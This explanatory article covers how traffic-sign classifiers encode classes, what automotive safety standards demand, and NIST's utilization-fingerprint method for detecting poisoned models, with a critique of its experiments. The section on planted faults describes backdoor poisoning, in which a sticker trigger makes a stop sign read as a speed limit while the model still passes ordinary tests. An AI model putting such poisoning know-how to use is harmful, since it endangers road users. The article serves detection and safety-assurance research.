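# Explaining how image classifiers encode their training data, and whether such explanations meet the safety requirements of automated driving

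## How a traffic-sign classifier learns, and what a safety argument must show

A traffic-sign classifier is a program that assigns an image of a road sign to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 50". The most accurate ones are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has adjusted until the outputs match the labels on thousands of example images. They make very few mistakes, but they contain no written rule for any sign, which makes it harder for a car maker to convince an assessor that a vehicle's software is acceptably safe. Some researchers therefore try to work out how a trained network represents each class internally (its class encoding) and explain it in a way that people can check. Whether a safety assessor can use such an explanation is disputed.

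### One stop sign, from pixels to decision

The network that a team from the Swiss institute IDSIA entered in a 2011 sign-recognition competition is a good example because *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) lists its layers. The team's software crops the stop sign from the camera frame and scales it to 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 6,912 numbers.

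The first layer is convolutional. It slides a small window, here 7 by 7 pixels, across the image. At every position, it multiplies the numbers in the window by a set of weights, called a kernel, and adds up the products. If the weights are positive on the left half and negative on the right, the sum is large where a bright region lies to the left of a dark one, so the kernel detects vertical edges. A fixed function then converts the sum into an activation. The usual choice today keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A 7-pixel window fits at 42 positions along each 48-pixel side of the image, so each of the layer's 100 kernels produces a 42 by 42 map of activations.

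A pooling layer then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. This loses some detail, but it also means that shifting a sign by a pixel or two barely changes the result. The network repeats convolution and pooling twice more. Each kernel in the second convolutional layer takes input from all 100 maps from the first, so it can respond to an arrangement of edges, such as a corner. A kernel in the third layer can respond to a combination of these arrangements. The network ends with two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every activation in the previous layer. The last layer has 43 units, one for each class of sign.

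| Layer | Numbers it puts out | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 48 × 48 = 6,912 | none |
| Convolution, 7 × 7 window | 100 × 42 × 42 = 176,400 | 14,700 |
| Pooling | 100 × 21 × 21 = 44,100 | none |
| Convolution, 4 × 4 window | 150 × 18 × 18 = 48,600 | 240,000 |
| Pooling | 150 × 9 × 9 = 12,150 | none |
| Convolution, 4 × 4 window | 250 × 6 × 6 = 9,000 | 600,000 |
| Pooling | 250 × 3 × 3 = 2,250 | none |
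| Fully connected | 300 | 675,000 |
| Fully connected (class scores) | 43 | 12,900 |

The layer sizes come from Stallkamp and colleagues. The weight counts follow from those sizes if each map takes input from every map in the previous layer. Excluding a few hundred additive constants, the total is about 1.54 million weights, which is small by current standards.

The 43 final numbers are class scores. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

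$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$. The program reports the class with the largest $p_k$. If "stop" leads the runner-up by five points, its $p$ is about 148 times as large, and the decision looks overwhelming. It may not deserve to. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, tested a sign classifier of their own and found softmax values at the maximum for a range of images that the network had got wrong.

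Anyone with patience can follow every multiplication in this calculation and see that "stop" scored highest, and by how much. But they still won't know whether that was because of the octagon, the red, the white letters or something in the background.

### How training sets the weights

The weights start out as random numbers, and the network's first guesses are worthless. Training corrects them using images that people have already labelled. The program runs a stop sign through the network, reads off the probability $p$ that came out for "stop", and computes a loss, usually $-\ln p$. A probability of 0.02 for the right class gives a loss of 3.9, and one of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Calculus then yields, for each weight $w$ separately, how much the loss $L$ would change if that weight changed a little, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

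$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Then it does the same with more images. IDSIA's networks each needed about 25 passes through the training set, roughly two hours of computing. The team also shifted, rotated and rescaled every image at random, differently on each pass, so that a network could not lower its loss by fitting the exact position of the sign in the frame.

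Nobody programs in the rule that a stop sign is a red octagon with white letters. The loss depends only on whether the classifier outputs the right class, so its weights can respond to the octagonal outline, the letters, or some mixture of features that has no name, as long as that is enough to separate stop signs from the other 42 classes in the training images. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that the classes come from training data and not from a formal specification, so what the model learned can differ from what the designer wanted.

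An engineer could not point to any line of code, or any obvious block of weights, in the finished classifier as the definition of a stop sign. The source code describes layers and window sizes, and would be the same if the 43 classes were breeds of dog. Everything specific to signs is in the weights, which are not sorted by class. A kernel in the first layer feeds the scores of all 43 classes.

### The German benchmark

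IDSIA trained on images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which researchers at Ruhr-Universität Bochum and the University of Copenhagen published for that competition. Others still use the benchmark, which has 43 classes, 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.

Stallkamp and colleagues took the images from about ten hours of video recorded in daylight on German roads in March, October and November 2010. As a car passes a sign, its camera records the sign many times, from small and distant to close and blurred. They discarded physical signs with fewer than 30 images, kept exactly 30 evenly spaced images of each of the others, and dropped classes with fewer than nine signs. They also put all images of each physical sign in the same set, because otherwise a network could score well on the test by recognising a particular sign from its training images.

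At 30 images per sign, the 12,630 test images show only 421 different physical signs. They therefore provide much less evidence of how often a classifier will fail on the road than images of 12,630 different signs would.

On this test, IDSIA's entry, which combined the outputs of several networks, classified 99.46% of the images correctly. The best human participant scored 99.22%, and the average over 32 people was 98.84%. Brunner and colleagues later got 99.27% from a single small network. The benchmark is now of little use for comparing the accuracy of methods, but it remains useful for studying how classifiers work internally because it has few classes, anybody can describe them in words, and mistakes in reading traffic signs matter.

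### Where sign recognition sits in a car

Most automated-driving software is modular. One module turns camera, radar and lidar data into a picture of the surroundings, another plans a path, another steers and brakes, and fixed interfaces connect them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., January 2026) describes this as the predominant design, with learned components in more and more of the modules. According to the paper, AI sign recognition already works on the road, but mostly to inform the driver, who sees the speed limit on a head-up display and decides what to do about it. A misread sign is a nuisance in that setting, but it becomes a hazard once the planning module acts on it without a human check.

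The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single trained system that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Such a model need not contain a sign classifier. If it stops at stop signs, it does so because the vehicles in its training examples did, and it may have no output labelled "stop sign" to test. Ullrich and colleagues consider the safety and explainability concerns greater here, because engineers can no longer validate one module at a time. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a joint work of the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, accepts that a safety argument for end-to-end systems is difficult to base on standards alone, because validated standards for them do not yet exist. A GTSRB classifier therefore represents the easier case, a separate component with a known task and a known list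 of answers.

### Where the trace stops

A function needs more than a good test score to be fit for a car. The manufacturer has to build a safety case (also called an assurance case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Much of the evidence consists of links between requirements, design and tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Traceability of Functional Safety Requirements in Automotive IP SoCs* quotes the main automotive safety standard's rule that every safety requirement needs references to its higher-level source, to a more detailed requirement or its realisation in the design, and to the specification of the test that verifies it.

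In ordinary software, tracing a safety requirement to the code that implements it is laborious but straightforward. Markus Borg, a software engineer at the Swedish research institute RISE, used the example of a requirement that a car in autonomous highway mode keep at least 50 metres from the traffic ahead. A line of code compares the measured distance with 50 and triggers braking if the distance is smaller. An engineer records the requirement's ID next to that line, a colleague reviews the line, and a test feeds in 49 metres and checks that the car brakes. An assessor who asks how the requirement is implemented can be shown that line.

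But the distance is to another vehicle, and in Borg's example a deep network must first find that vehicle in a camera image. He raised this difficulty at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in January 2019. The seminar report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), records his question of what happens when a trace link from a safety requirement ends in a deep neural network. He and two colleagues had already raised it in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), where they asked whether the links must reach specific parts of the network or could point to training images instead.

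The downward link, from the requirement to the part of the implementation that fulfils it, is missing. The upward link is intact, since everybody knows why a car should recognise stop signs, and so is the link to a test. Engineers can also make the requirement more precise before they apply it to the network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from a requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing and arrives at a measurable one: the boxes that the detector draws around them may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

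In the slides for his talk *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks*, Borg (2019) offered three places where the link might end: the trained network's parameter values, the examples used to train and test it, or a human-readable model of the network.

The parameter values are the implementation, and an engineer can list all 1.54 million of them. But a reviewer cannot use that list to check how the classifier recognizes one class of sign, because it is too long and most of the values also affect the other 42 classes.

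People can inspect training examples, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains why a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, including those nobody has collected, while a training set covers only the images in it. Several hundred pictures of stop signs therefore don't establish what the network will do with a new one.

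The remaining option is a readable model, which describes in human terms what the network does when it outputs "stop". This option is attractive, and it would restore the link if the description were true of the network, but nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

Borg suspected that assessors would want several of these links at once, because safety evidence tends to be exhaustive. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue that a neural network's code is not comparable to classical code, and that requirements for tasks that need a network typically cannot be refined into low-level requirements. They therefore look for substitutes for the traditional traces.

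### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, define the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is partly implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers use to build it. They give three causes: the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to rely on human interpretation. For a learned classifier, the labels and training images largely serve as the specification, so there is also a gap between the intention and the data.

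Even for a task as simple as classifying traffic signs, GTSRB's labels and scoring leave out distinctions that matter for safe driving. The label "stop" means that a cropped picture contains a stop sign. It doesn't indicate whether the car must stop, because a stop sign that faces the side road, or one on the back of a lorry, gets the same label. Stallkamp and colleagues also counted every misclassification equally, on the ground that every sign is equally important. That is reasonable for a competition, but on the road, mistaking a stop sign for a priority-road sign is far more dangerous than mistaking a limit of 70 for a limit of 80.

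Burton and colleagues think that learning from examples only moves the specification problem. Engineers no longer have to say in full what they want, but they now have to demonstrate that the network learned it. Burton and colleagues give the example of a video in which a network assigns one object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the network assigns 26% to pedestrian and 67% to road sign.

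### What the standards are for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one piece of university guidance divide this territory between them.

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which ISO (2018) adapted from a general standard for electrical and electronic systems. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems, such as those due to a software bug or a broken chip. According to *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026), the standard mandates coding guidelines, static analysis (automatic checks of source code) and systematic testing. It does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018) states explicitly.

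ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that omission. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where every part works as built but the specification is incomplete or the performance is not good enough. An example is a classifier that misreads a stop sign in fog.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), deals specifically with AI. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of deep networks. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while the conventional software and hardware around it stay under ISO 26262.

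AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is guidance rather than a standard. It gives a procedure for writing the part of the safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. The procedure has six stages, from the component's scope and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, with a reusable pattern of argument for each. It starts from safety requirements already set for the whole vehicle.

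### Three ways to be wrong about a sign

Why a classifier misreads signs matters as much as how often it does, because different kinds of fault show up differently in tests.

The simplest kind is the ordinary error, in which the network misclassifies an image that is hard or unlike its training images. More than 15% of the errors of IDSIA's committee came from one physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign photographed in such strong light that its yellow centre had mostly washed out in half of the pictures. Errors like this appear in any test set with enough bright days, and an engineer who finds one can usually guess the cause and collect more data.

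A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. GTSRB has a mild example. A third of its images show speed-limit signs, which are round. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a simple linear baseline classifier could tell round signs from triangular ones but easily mistook other round signs for speed limits, because it relied too heavily on roundness. The test exposed this fault because it included many other round signs, but it would not have done so if all the round signs in the test set had been speed limits. Shortcuts usually carry this risk because people tend to split one collection at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same coincidences.

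To plant a fault, someone with access to the training data adds a small mark to some of the images, such as a yellow sticker on stop signs, and changes their labels to "speed limit 80". The network learns both the ordinary signs and the exception, so the poisoned model classifies clean signs correctly but fails when the sticker, called the trigger, is present. *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studies poisoned sign classifiers whose triggers an attacker could physically attach to a sign. A normal test set contains no triggers, so a poisoned model can score as well on it as a clean one. The standards do not help much either. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, and Borg's fault tree for a missed vehicle has branches for mislabelled data, missing data and software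 bugs, but none for an adversary.

A large and varied test set might provide enough evidence about ordinary errors, so the other two kinds are the main reason to look inside the classifier.

### Three views and three disputes

The NIST researchers propose measuring the trained network as it is. For each class of images, they record which of its possible outputs each computation unit uses, and treat the resulting pattern as that class's encoding. Other researchers avoid having to decipher the network by building the classifier so that it must first predict named concepts, such as "octagonal" or "red border", and derive the sign from those. A third group doubts that a safety case needs to explain how the network works internally. They would base the case on thorough testing before the car is sold and on monitors that catch failures while it drives.

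The dispute is over three questions. The first is whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the network actually computes rather than merely sounding plausible. The second is whether they reveal shortcuts and planted faults that testing would have missed. The third is whether explanations that do both are the kind of evidence the safety standards require.

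## The case for measuring how each class is encoded inside the network

In the NIST measurements, Peter Bajcsy and his colleagues calculate how much of its possible output each part of a network uses for a given sign. *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* introduced the method in 2022. Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2025) described it in a book chapter, *Explaining poisoned AI models*. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the newest account in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, as part of the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on faults that attackers plant in AI models.

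### What the NIST team hopes to get from it

The NIST team proposes that a planted exception to a class should use some of the network's capacity. A network that has learned "a stop sign with a yellow sticker is a speed limit" has in effect learned a hidden class, so some of its computation units should produce a wider range of outputs than they would in a clean network. As support, the team cites an earlier defence that removed planted faults by cutting units out of the network. That defence would not have worked if the fault had been spread evenly across all the units.

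Reese and colleagues list several uses for such measurements. Engineers could sort large numbers of models into clean and suspect ones. They could identify which parts of a network a class uses alone and which it shares with other classes, leaving fewer places to search for the cause of a failure. The measurements could also guide the design of smaller networks, because a unit that hardly uses its range is probably larger than it needs to be.

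These measurements can also help a reviewer. The report describes a changed pattern of use as a possible "coarse indicator of tampering" with the training data, and calls for models that people can check with a manageable amount of work. *Supporting Trusted Reuse of AI Models*, Bajcsy's invited talk for physicists, proposed fingerprints that trace a shared model back to its training data, for laboratories that reuse models they did not train. A regulator who receives a classifier and a folder of images has much the same problem, since the regulator did not train the model either.

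Measuring how each class is encoded comes close to providing the link between a safety requirement and the network that Borg describes as missing. Unlike a list of weights, a measurement taken at every unit using only images of stop signs is at least specific to one class. Whether a reviewer can learn anything from it about how the network recognises that class depends on the details of the measurement.

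### From an image to strings of zeros and ones

The team treats a network as a computation graph, a diagram in which each box is one operation, called a computation unit, and the arrows show where its output goes next. The operation may be a convolution, a pooling step, or one of the rescaling steps that modern networks put between them. The team places a probe after each unit, a piece of code that copies the unit's output as an image passes through. ResNet101, a standard image network about a hundred layers deep, gets 286 probes.

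Most of the detailed results come from one of these units, an early convolution labeled layer1.2.conv2. For every image, it produces 64 maps, or channels, of 56 by 56 activations. The team's software replaces each positive activation with a 1 and every other activation with a 0. Each position in the map then has a string of 64 zeros and ones, with one digit from each channel. The team counts each string as a tensor-state, although the NIST papers call the whole array the tensor-state and each string one of its values. One image yields 56 × 56 = 3,136 strings, and 2,500 images yield 7.84 million. The unit could in principle produce $2^{64}$ different strings, about 18 quintillion.

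Cutting activations at zero is crude, because 0.01 and 100 both become 1 even though they affect the next layer very differently. But without the cut there would be nothing to count, because two sets of 64 real numbers almost never match exactly.

The cut comes from *Assessing Intelligence in Artificial Neural Networks* (Schaub and Hotaling, 2020). Schaub and Hotaling wanted to know how small a network could be and still do its job. They trained tens of thousands of small networks to read handwritten digits, recorded which neurons in a layer fired for each image, and used entropy to measure how evenly the layer used its possible firing patterns. They combined this "neural efficiency" with accuracy in a single score. Among their convolutional networks, the one with the best score classified 96.84% of the test digits correctly. The most accurate one reached 99.16% but had about 31,000 times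 as many parameters. Such a measure can therefore pick out networks that are much too big for their task. The NIST team kept the cut and the entropy formula, but computed them separately for each class and applied them to networks of a realistic size.

### Three ways to measure utilization

Suppose a unit has $n$ possible states. After running all images of one class, the team knows how many different states turned up, $u$, and what fraction of the observations fell on each state $i$, $q_i$. It computes three numbers from these:

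$$\eta^{\text{state}} = \frac{u}{n} \qquad\quad \eta^{H} = \frac{-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i}{\log_2 n} \qquad\quad \eta^{KL} = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{1/n}$$

Unlike the share of states used, $\eta^{\text{state}}$, the normalised entropy, $\eta^{H}$, accounts for how often each state occurs. It is the entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state occurred, divided by its maximum possible value. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\eta^{KL}$, measures in bits how far the observed frequencies are from a uniform distribution. A high divergence means low utilization, whereas high values of the other two measures mean high utilization.

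For example, a unit with two outputs has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a class produces eight observations, of which six are 00, one is 01 and one is 10, then the share of states that occur is three out of four, or 0.75. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 2 × 0.125 × 3, or about 1.06 bits. The maximum is 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is about 0.53. The divergence is the difference between the maximum and the entropy, about 0.94 bits.

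| Observations of 00, 01, 10, 11 | Share of states used | Normalised entropy | KL divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 bits |
| 6, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.94 bits |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The formulas here differ slightly from those printed in the NIST paper, which don't quite work. The printed formulas for all three measures use the number of times each state occurs divided by $n$. In the middle row of the table, this would make the share 6/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2, although it is described as at most 1, and the probabilities used in the entropy would also add up to 2. The formulas here follow the paper's description of the measures by counting distinct states for the share and using observed frequencies for the entropy and the divergence.

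The share of states used is uninformative for a unit in a real network. With 7.84 million observations and $2^{64}$ states, it cannot exceed about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, whatever the network has learned. If the reference is uniform over all states, the divergence equals $\log_2 n \times (1 - \eta^{H})$ and so adds no information beyond the entropy. It becomes a separate measure if the reference gives each class its own portion of the states, as an earlier NIST version did. A negative value then suggests that the unit is too small to keep the classes apart. The ResNet101 experiments rely almost entirely on the entropy.

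### Class encodings and fingerprints

A sign's class encoding is the ordered list of 286 utilization values that ResNet101 produces for it. A model with 17 classes has 17 such lists, which together form its fingerprint, a table of 17 × 286 = 4,862 numbers. A coloured graph also shows the encoding, with each unit shaded from dark blue for about 1% utilization to dark red for about 31%.

The method looks for patterns at three scales. It can compare the fingerprints of whole models, or the encodings of different classes within one model. For a single unit, it can mark where a class's most frequent states occur in the original images. Only this last step produces something a person could recognise as part of a sign.

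The encoding records how many states a class uses and how evenly it uses them, but not which ones. In the toy example, a class whose eight images gave 11 six times, 10 once and 01 once would score the same as the class in the middle row, even though each class's most common state never occurs in the other. *AI Model Utilization Measurements* shows the same problem in real networks, where two different signs have the same utilization pattern. An engineer who saw only that pattern would not know which sign the network had processed, so calling these numbers an "encoding" slightly overstates what they contain. The raw states do contain this information, and the team keeps them as its baseline record, but there are millions per unit, too many for anyone to read.

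Equally accurate networks can also differ in entropy. *Ps and Qs* (2021) applied Schaub and Hotaling's measure to networks that sort particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. It notes that neural efficiency "does not directly correlate" with performance. A fingerprint is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier works, and although it was not proposed as one, a safety assessor might easily take it that way.

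### The experiments on sign classifiers

The team measured 108 trained models from the TrojAI programme for the 2022 paper. The programme's software generates training images by pasting a traffic sign, often an invented one, onto a street scene from public driving videos, then varying the crop, angle and blending. In the poisoned models, the trigger is either a coloured polygon on the sign, like a sticker, or an Instagram filter over the whole image.

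To illustrate how whole models can be compared, Reese and colleagues use four ResNet101 networks from a set of 1,008 classifiers, half of which are poisoned. Every model in the set classifies more than 99% of its images correctly. The first of the four is clean. The second has one trigger, the Kelvin filter, which reduces the colours to greens, browns and oranges. The third has two filters as triggers, and the fourth has two polygons. Each model learned its own random selection of signs, so class 5 in one is a different sign from class 5 in another. Because the fingerprints therefore cannot be compared cell by cell, the team compared the overall spread of utilization values.

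The four spreads are about the same, but only the three poisoned models have values between 16% and 18%, between 18.5% and 19%, and between 29.5% and 31.5%. The values in the two lower bands come from the first units of the network, and those in the upper band come from a few units soon after them, including layer1.2.conv2. The team concludes that work to explain the difference between clean and poisoned classes can start with these units.

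That conclusion rests on a single clean model. The bands are narrow, and the team found them by looking at the results. Any two clean models trained on different signs might well differ by a few such gaps. The set contained about 500 clean models, so the team could have checked whether the bands stay empty in another fifty, though this would have been slow.

To examine a single unit, the team used a model poisoned with the Kelvin filter. They gave the model 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 filtered images of one sign, a stop sign for a pedestrian crossing, and counted the states at layer1.2.conv2.

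| | Ordinary images | Images with the Kelvin filter |
|---|---|---|
| States recorded | 7,840,000 | 7,840,000 |
| Different states among them | 5,366,576 | 3,734,889 |
| Normalised entropy | 33% | 30.6% |

It then marked in red every place where a common state, one that occurred more than 100 times, appeared. In the ordinary images, the red covered the sky, stretches of road without shadows, and a few clusters of pixels inside the sign. In the filtered images, the common states followed the earth tones and grouped together parts of the picture with different meanings, such as the sky, the road and the interior of the sign. Only 35 states were common in both sets, and almost none of these lay on the sign.

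The sky and the road are awkward results for a method meant to show how a network stores a stop sign. The count treats every position in the image alike, so a patch of sky contributes as much as a patch of sign. The software that made the training images chose the street scene at random, so the sky is presumably common in the images of every other class too. Reese and colleagues point out that other researchers have found that backgrounds matter for accurate prediction. That may be true, but the fact that a state is common on the sky doesn't show that the network uses the sky to classify the image. To show that, researchers would have to change the sky and check whether the classification changes.

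### How the number of images limits the result

An entropy of 33% is close to the maximum for layer1.2.conv2, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the unit's capacity is unused. Entropy is highest when every observation falls on a different state, and even then $N$ observations give only $\log_2 N$ bits. For this unit, that is $\log_2 7{,}840{,}000$, or 22.9 bits. The formula divides this by 64, so the result cannot exceed 35.8% for any sign, any training data, or any network with this architecture.

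The ordinary images reach 33% utilization out of a possible 35.8% because most of the states they produce are new. The 7.8 million observations contain 5.4 million different states, so each state appears about one and a half times on average. With so few observations per state, adding more images would keep adding new states and raising the measured utilization. The 33% therefore depends at least as much on the set of 2,500 images as on the network.

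The ceiling also varies from unit to unit, for reasons that have nothing to do with traffic signs. Deeper in ResNet101 the maps get smaller, so there are fewer observations, while the number of channels grows, so there are more bits to fill. The standard layer sizes give these limits for 2,500 images:

| Convolution in ResNet101 | Channels | Map size | States recorded | Highest possible entropy utilization |
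|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 64 | 112 × 112 | 31,360,000 | 38.9% |
| First stage (layer1.2.conv2) | 64 | 56 × 56 | 7,840,000 | 35.8% |
| Second stage | 128 | 28 × 28 | 1,960,000 | 16.3% |
| Third stage | 256 | 14 × 14 | 490,000 | 7.4% |
| Fourth stage | 512 | 7 × 7 | 122,500 | 3.3% |

On a graph coloured from 1% to 31%, the last stage must be dark blue. The colours mostly reflect the shape of the architecture, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the network stores its classes in the early layers and does not use the late ones. The effect appears even between adjacent layers. The convolution right after layer1.2.conv2 has 256 channels on the same grid, so it cannot exceed 8.9%.

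Schaub and Hotaling had already run into this limit. When they passed 60,000 training images through a large final layer, they saw only 60,000 states, and no change to the training could raise the entropy of such layers any further. The NIST team also notes that utilization never falls as the amount of training data grows, and it mentions building a model to extrapolate from fewer images. But it reports its percentages without the ceiling, which makes them hard to interpret.

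Two sets of 2,500 images can still be compared at the same unit because they have the same ceiling. The drop from 33% to 30.6%, or from about 21.1 to 19.6 bits, is therefore a real difference between the ordinary and the filtered images, though its cause is less clear.

### Was it the poisoning or the filter?

From this comparison, Reese and colleagues conclude that a poisoned model would have "completely independent tensor-states" for clean and poisoned images, even though a person would put both in the same sign category. But the filtered images differ from the ordinary ones in two ways, since they carry the trigger and also have fewer colours.

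Fewer colours would lower the count of unique states in any network. Layer1.2.conv2 is an early unit, and early units respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour. If a filter turns a blue sky and a grey road into similar shades of brown, we would expect their states to merge. The team itself explains that the filter narrows the range of colours, which reduces the number of unique states and therefore the utilization of some units. The largest drops, of about ten percentage points, are in the first units of the network, where an effect of colour alone should be strongest.

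To separate the two causes, the NIST team would have needed to run the filtered images through a clean model too. If the entropy there had also dropped from 33% to about 30.6%, the planted fault would not explain the drop in the faulty model. If it had stayed at 33%, the team would have had strong evidence that the fault was the cause. The team reports no such run, which would have taken about 25 minutes of computing at its own processing speed.

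The two sets of images also did not show the same scenes with and without the filter, so some of the difference in the common states may come from different backgrounds. With 2,500 images in each set, the background differences should mostly average out in the totals, but they matter more for the conclusions drawn from a handful of red-marked images.

The same doubt applies to the comparison of the four models. The filtered stop sign scored 30.6% at layer1.2.conv2, within the band from 29.5% to 31.5% that appeared at that unit in the poisoned models but not in the clean one. If the fingerprints of the poisoned models include triggered images, the filter alone may have produced the band. That would not explain the model with the polygons as easily, because a polygon covers only a small part of the image. That model is probably the best evidence that the band reflects more than the triggers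 in the images.

The team assumed at the outset that a hidden class would increase the utilization of some units, but found a decrease with the Kelvin filter. This result doesn't support the assumption, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the assumption is about what a model does with all its classes and the measurement is about one set of images.

### A smaller experiment with a better design

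An earlier experiment by NIST researchers, which Reese and colleagues also describe, avoids the missing-control problem. It uses the Neural Network Calculator, a browser-based simulator that trains tiny networks to separate blue dots from orange dots on a plane. The researchers plant a fault by relabeling the dots in a small region. They then measure a network trained with the fault and one trained without it on the same clean dots, so any difference must come from the networks.

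The researchers used a network with six hidden layers of eight nodes each, and the version of the KL divergence that gives each class its own portion of the states. The faulty network did use the states of the affected class more fully. The divergence for that class was lower by at least 0.454 at every layer, and the divergence for the other class was higher by at least 0.702. When the researchers made the relabelled region 2.25 times as large, the differences grew by factors of 2.24 and 2.37. The differences grew nearly in proportion to the size of the fault, so they were probably related to it.

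The measurements are noisy because networks that start from different random weights end up with different states even when they learn from the same data. The researchers found that retraining alone moved the divergence by a standard deviation of about 0.46, which was about the size of the smaller of the two effects. On a harder pattern, two interleaved spirals, the differences shrank to a few hundredths, far below the noise, so the report's only conclusion is that the fault is "likely in both classes".

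A car maker that receives a single classifier from a supplier has no clean version to compare it with. It would have to train several clean networks, measure how much their fingerprints vary, and check whether the supplier's model falls outside that range. ResNet101 is much larger than the networks in the simulator, and the NIST paper does not state how large a planted fault would have to be to stand out in it.

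### What the measurement costs

Reese and colleagues report that one run, which covers a single class, took 24.46 minutes on average on an NVIDIA Titan RTX, a powerful desktop graphics card. Each run put 2,500 images through ResNet101 with all 286 probes. The memory requirement reached 140.6 gigabytes for one model, according to a formula in the 2022 paper. At that speed, a model with 17 classes needs about seven hours, and fingerprinting all 1,008 models in the TrojAI set would take one card more than nine months. The method is practical for a manufacturer with one sign classifier to check, since GTSRB's 43 classes would take less than a day.

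Searching for patterns is the more serious obstacle. To learn which units are shared by a group of classes, such as all round signs or all signs with a red border, the team has to choose which groups to compare. A model with 40 classes has $2^{40}$ possible groups, or about $10^{12}$. A program that checked a million groups per second would need almost two weeks for one model, and a person would then have to sort through a list of coincidences.

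The NIST team found its patterns by eye, comparing coloured graphs and marked images, rather than by measuring how each class is encoded. It says that a human is always part of the process. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it is weak safety evidence because two reviewers may see different patterns in the same graph, and the team gives no rule for deciding who is right.

### A race against model complexity

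Reese and colleagues describe a race between the resources needed to explain models and the growth of models and training sets. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, suspects that explanation will not keep up with model complexity.

He argues that explanations become less faithful as models grow. Experiments have shown that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation, which limits how much an explanation can contain. Models have no such limit, so an explanation of the same form has to compress a larger model more. This compression loses information, because only a full list of parameters and activations captures everything that went into a prediction. Pictures can carry more information than text, but they are also limited.

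The fingerprint fits this description well. ResNet101 has more than 40 million weights, and its fingerprint in the four-model comparison has 4,862 numbers. The team turns these numbers into colours because there are too many to read. A network with twice as many channels per unit would have about four times as many weights but a fingerprint of the same size.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the intuition. He measures the complexity of a function $f$ by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. He defines an explanation of $f$ as another function $g$ that takes the same inputs and approximates the outputs of $f$, and proves that if $K(g) < K(f)$, then $g$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input. If $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be greater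 than $K(g)$.

The theorem is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. It guarantees at least one disagreement, which might be on an image of random static that no camera will ever take. Rao also shows that an explanation limited to one region of the inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate there. An engineer who wants to understand how a classifier handles stop signs in daylight is looking for this kind of local explanation. A network with 40 million weights may also be less complex than its size suggests, since a much shorter program might compute the same function.

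A fingerprint isn't an explanation in Rao's sense, because it doesn't take an image and return a class. It therefore makes no predictions that could differ from the network's, but a reviewer also can't use it to predict how the network will classify the next stop sign. A reviewer can use it more like a medical scan, comparing it with other fingerprints to notice whether something looks odd, provided there are enough normal ones to compare it with.

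Sarkar thinks losing the race may matter less than it seems. For centuries, people made good predictions with incorrect models of the planets, and much of what AI does is low-stakes work that nobody wants explained. However, he lists autonomous vehicles among the applications where errors have serious consequences and explanation is essential.

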